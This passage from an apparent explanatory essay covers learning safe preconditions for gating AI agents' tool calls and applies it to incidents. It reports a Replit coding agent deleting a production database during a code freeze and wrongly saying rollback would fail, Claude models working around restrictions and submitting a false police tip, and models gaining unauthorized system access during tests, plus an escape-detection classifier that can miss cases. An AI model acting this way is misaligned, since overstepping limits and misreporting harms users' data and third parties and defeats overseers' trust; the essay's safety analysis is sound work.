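- The record shows every fact before and after each action, without errors.
- Every recorded run succeeded.
- Effects are deterministic and do not depend on further conditions.
- The vocabulary includes every fact that affects whether the action works.

The last assumption brings back the qualification problem. If the tool fails on files that another program has locked, and nobody recorded locks, the learned schema can allow a call that fails.

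### What survives when some facts are hidden

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) drops the assumption that the record shows every fact. Its first algorithm removes a condition only if a run shows that the condition was false before the action and also shows its value afterwards. The value before the action alone would prove that the condition isn't required. But without the value afterwards, the algorithm could not tell whether the action changed the fact, and the effects it learned might be wrong.

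The schema is still never too loose, but it can be too strict to be useful. Suppose the record never shows whether files are shared. The algorithm begins with every possible condition, including both shared(f) and not shared(f), and keeps both because it finds no evidence against either. No file can meet both, so the gate would block every deletion.

To guarantee that the schema becomes useful, Le and colleagues assume bounded concealment. Whenever an action succeeds while an unnecessary condition is false, the record must include the relevant fact both before and after the action with at least a fixed probability. The amount of data needed can still grow quickly as facts are visible less often. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the algorithm learned the exact preconditions from 6 observed actions when every fact was visible. It needed 55 when each fact was visible 30% of the time, and 563 at 10%.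 A fact visible 10% of the time is visible both before and after an action only 1% of the time, which explains the roughly hundredfold increase.

A second algorithm also uses indirect evidence. If a fact was false before two actions, hidden between them and true at the end, at least one of the actions made it true. The algorithm keeps both possibilities and gives them to a conformant planner, which looks for a plan that works either way. Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve more problems from the same observations.

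They compared their first algorithm with FAMA, which looks for any schema consistent with the observations. In ten simulated domains, every action that their algorithm's preconditions allowed was possible, compared with between 77% and 100% for FAMA. The guarantee still requires deterministic actions and correct values for all visible facts. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) works from images instead and chooses the model that makes the observations most probable. This does not by itself ensure that the preconditions are strict enough.

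### Why success does not teach authorization

In the three-run example, somebody deleted `log` without a backup and deleted `plan` while colleagues were using it. The tool reported success both times, so the method dropped both of the owner's conditions. That is correct for executability but wrong for authorization, because a single violation that the tool reports as a success is enough to remove the rule.

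Failed runs don't fill the gap. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses them to build a second, optimistic schema, which allows every call that the evidence has not ruled out. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) keeps both a strict and an optimistic schema and lets the agent try informative actions to narrow the difference. This works if forbidden calls fail. But if the agent tries deleting a colleague's file, the call succeeds, so the agent learns that the call is possible and the colleague loses the file.

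A designer can adapt the strict method by using only runs that a reviewer has marked as permitted. Every authorization condition then held before every run in the set, so the same proof shows that the method can keep unnecessary conditions but cannot drop a necessary one. In the example, the reviewer would exclude the second and third runs, and the schema would keep all four conditions from the first. The method still depends on the vocabulary. It also depends on the reviewer noticing every violation, because one wrongly approved run can remove a condition that held before hundreds of correct ones.

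### Replit's agent and the production database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which lets users build and run software online. On July 18, he posted that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reproduces the post and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

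Either of two preconditions would have blocked the deletion. One is that no freeze is in force. Lemkin knew about the freeze, but a gate could have checked for it only if Replit had given users a place to record it outside the conversation. The precondition should be stated positively, such as changes_allowed(project), so that a missing entry blocks the call.

The other precondition is test(db), which requires that the database be used only for testing. Replit ran the platform, so it could know what each database was for. But Masad's first fix was to separate development and production databases automatically, which suggests that one database could previously serve both purposes. For such a database, test(db) would have been false, and the gate would have blocked the deletion along with much of the agent's ordinary work, so separating the databases makes the precondition practical.

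A third precondition, that the database has a backup, might not have stopped the deletion. According to The Stack, Masad wrote that Replit had backups and could restore a project with one click. The precondition would then have been met, though the data would have been recoverable. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. A gate that accepted the agent's statements as facts would have recorded false information about the backups.

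Somebody could have listed the first two conditions. Software teams routinely declare freezes and keep test data apart from live data, and Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The deletion happened because no program enforced these conditions on every route to the database, including any shell command that could reach it, rather than because of the qualification problem.

### Claude on real websites

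In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

If submitting a form is a tool call, submit(site, text), then the precondition may_write(site) would have blocked it. This precondition holds when the task permits sending data to the site. A gate could have checked it easily, because the call contains the site's address and whoever sets up a test can list the sites that belong to the test.

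Hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule against false tips to the police, but a positive precondition makes that rule unnecessary. The gate blocks the tool call because the police site is not on the list. A designer who cannot foresee every harm can often still name the few places where the agent needs to write. This is harder for internal use, where an agent may have real work to do on many sites and the list would have to change with each task. After the incidents, Anthropic took the blunter measure of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

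An earlier set of incidents had a different cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Isolation of the environment is an obvious precondition for an attack in such a test, but a gate that relied on the planned setup would have wrongly recorded that condition as true.

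Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can catch situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also miss them. A probe checks a test environment's isolation more directly. Before the first test, a program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the gate can block the tests from starting if the address responds.
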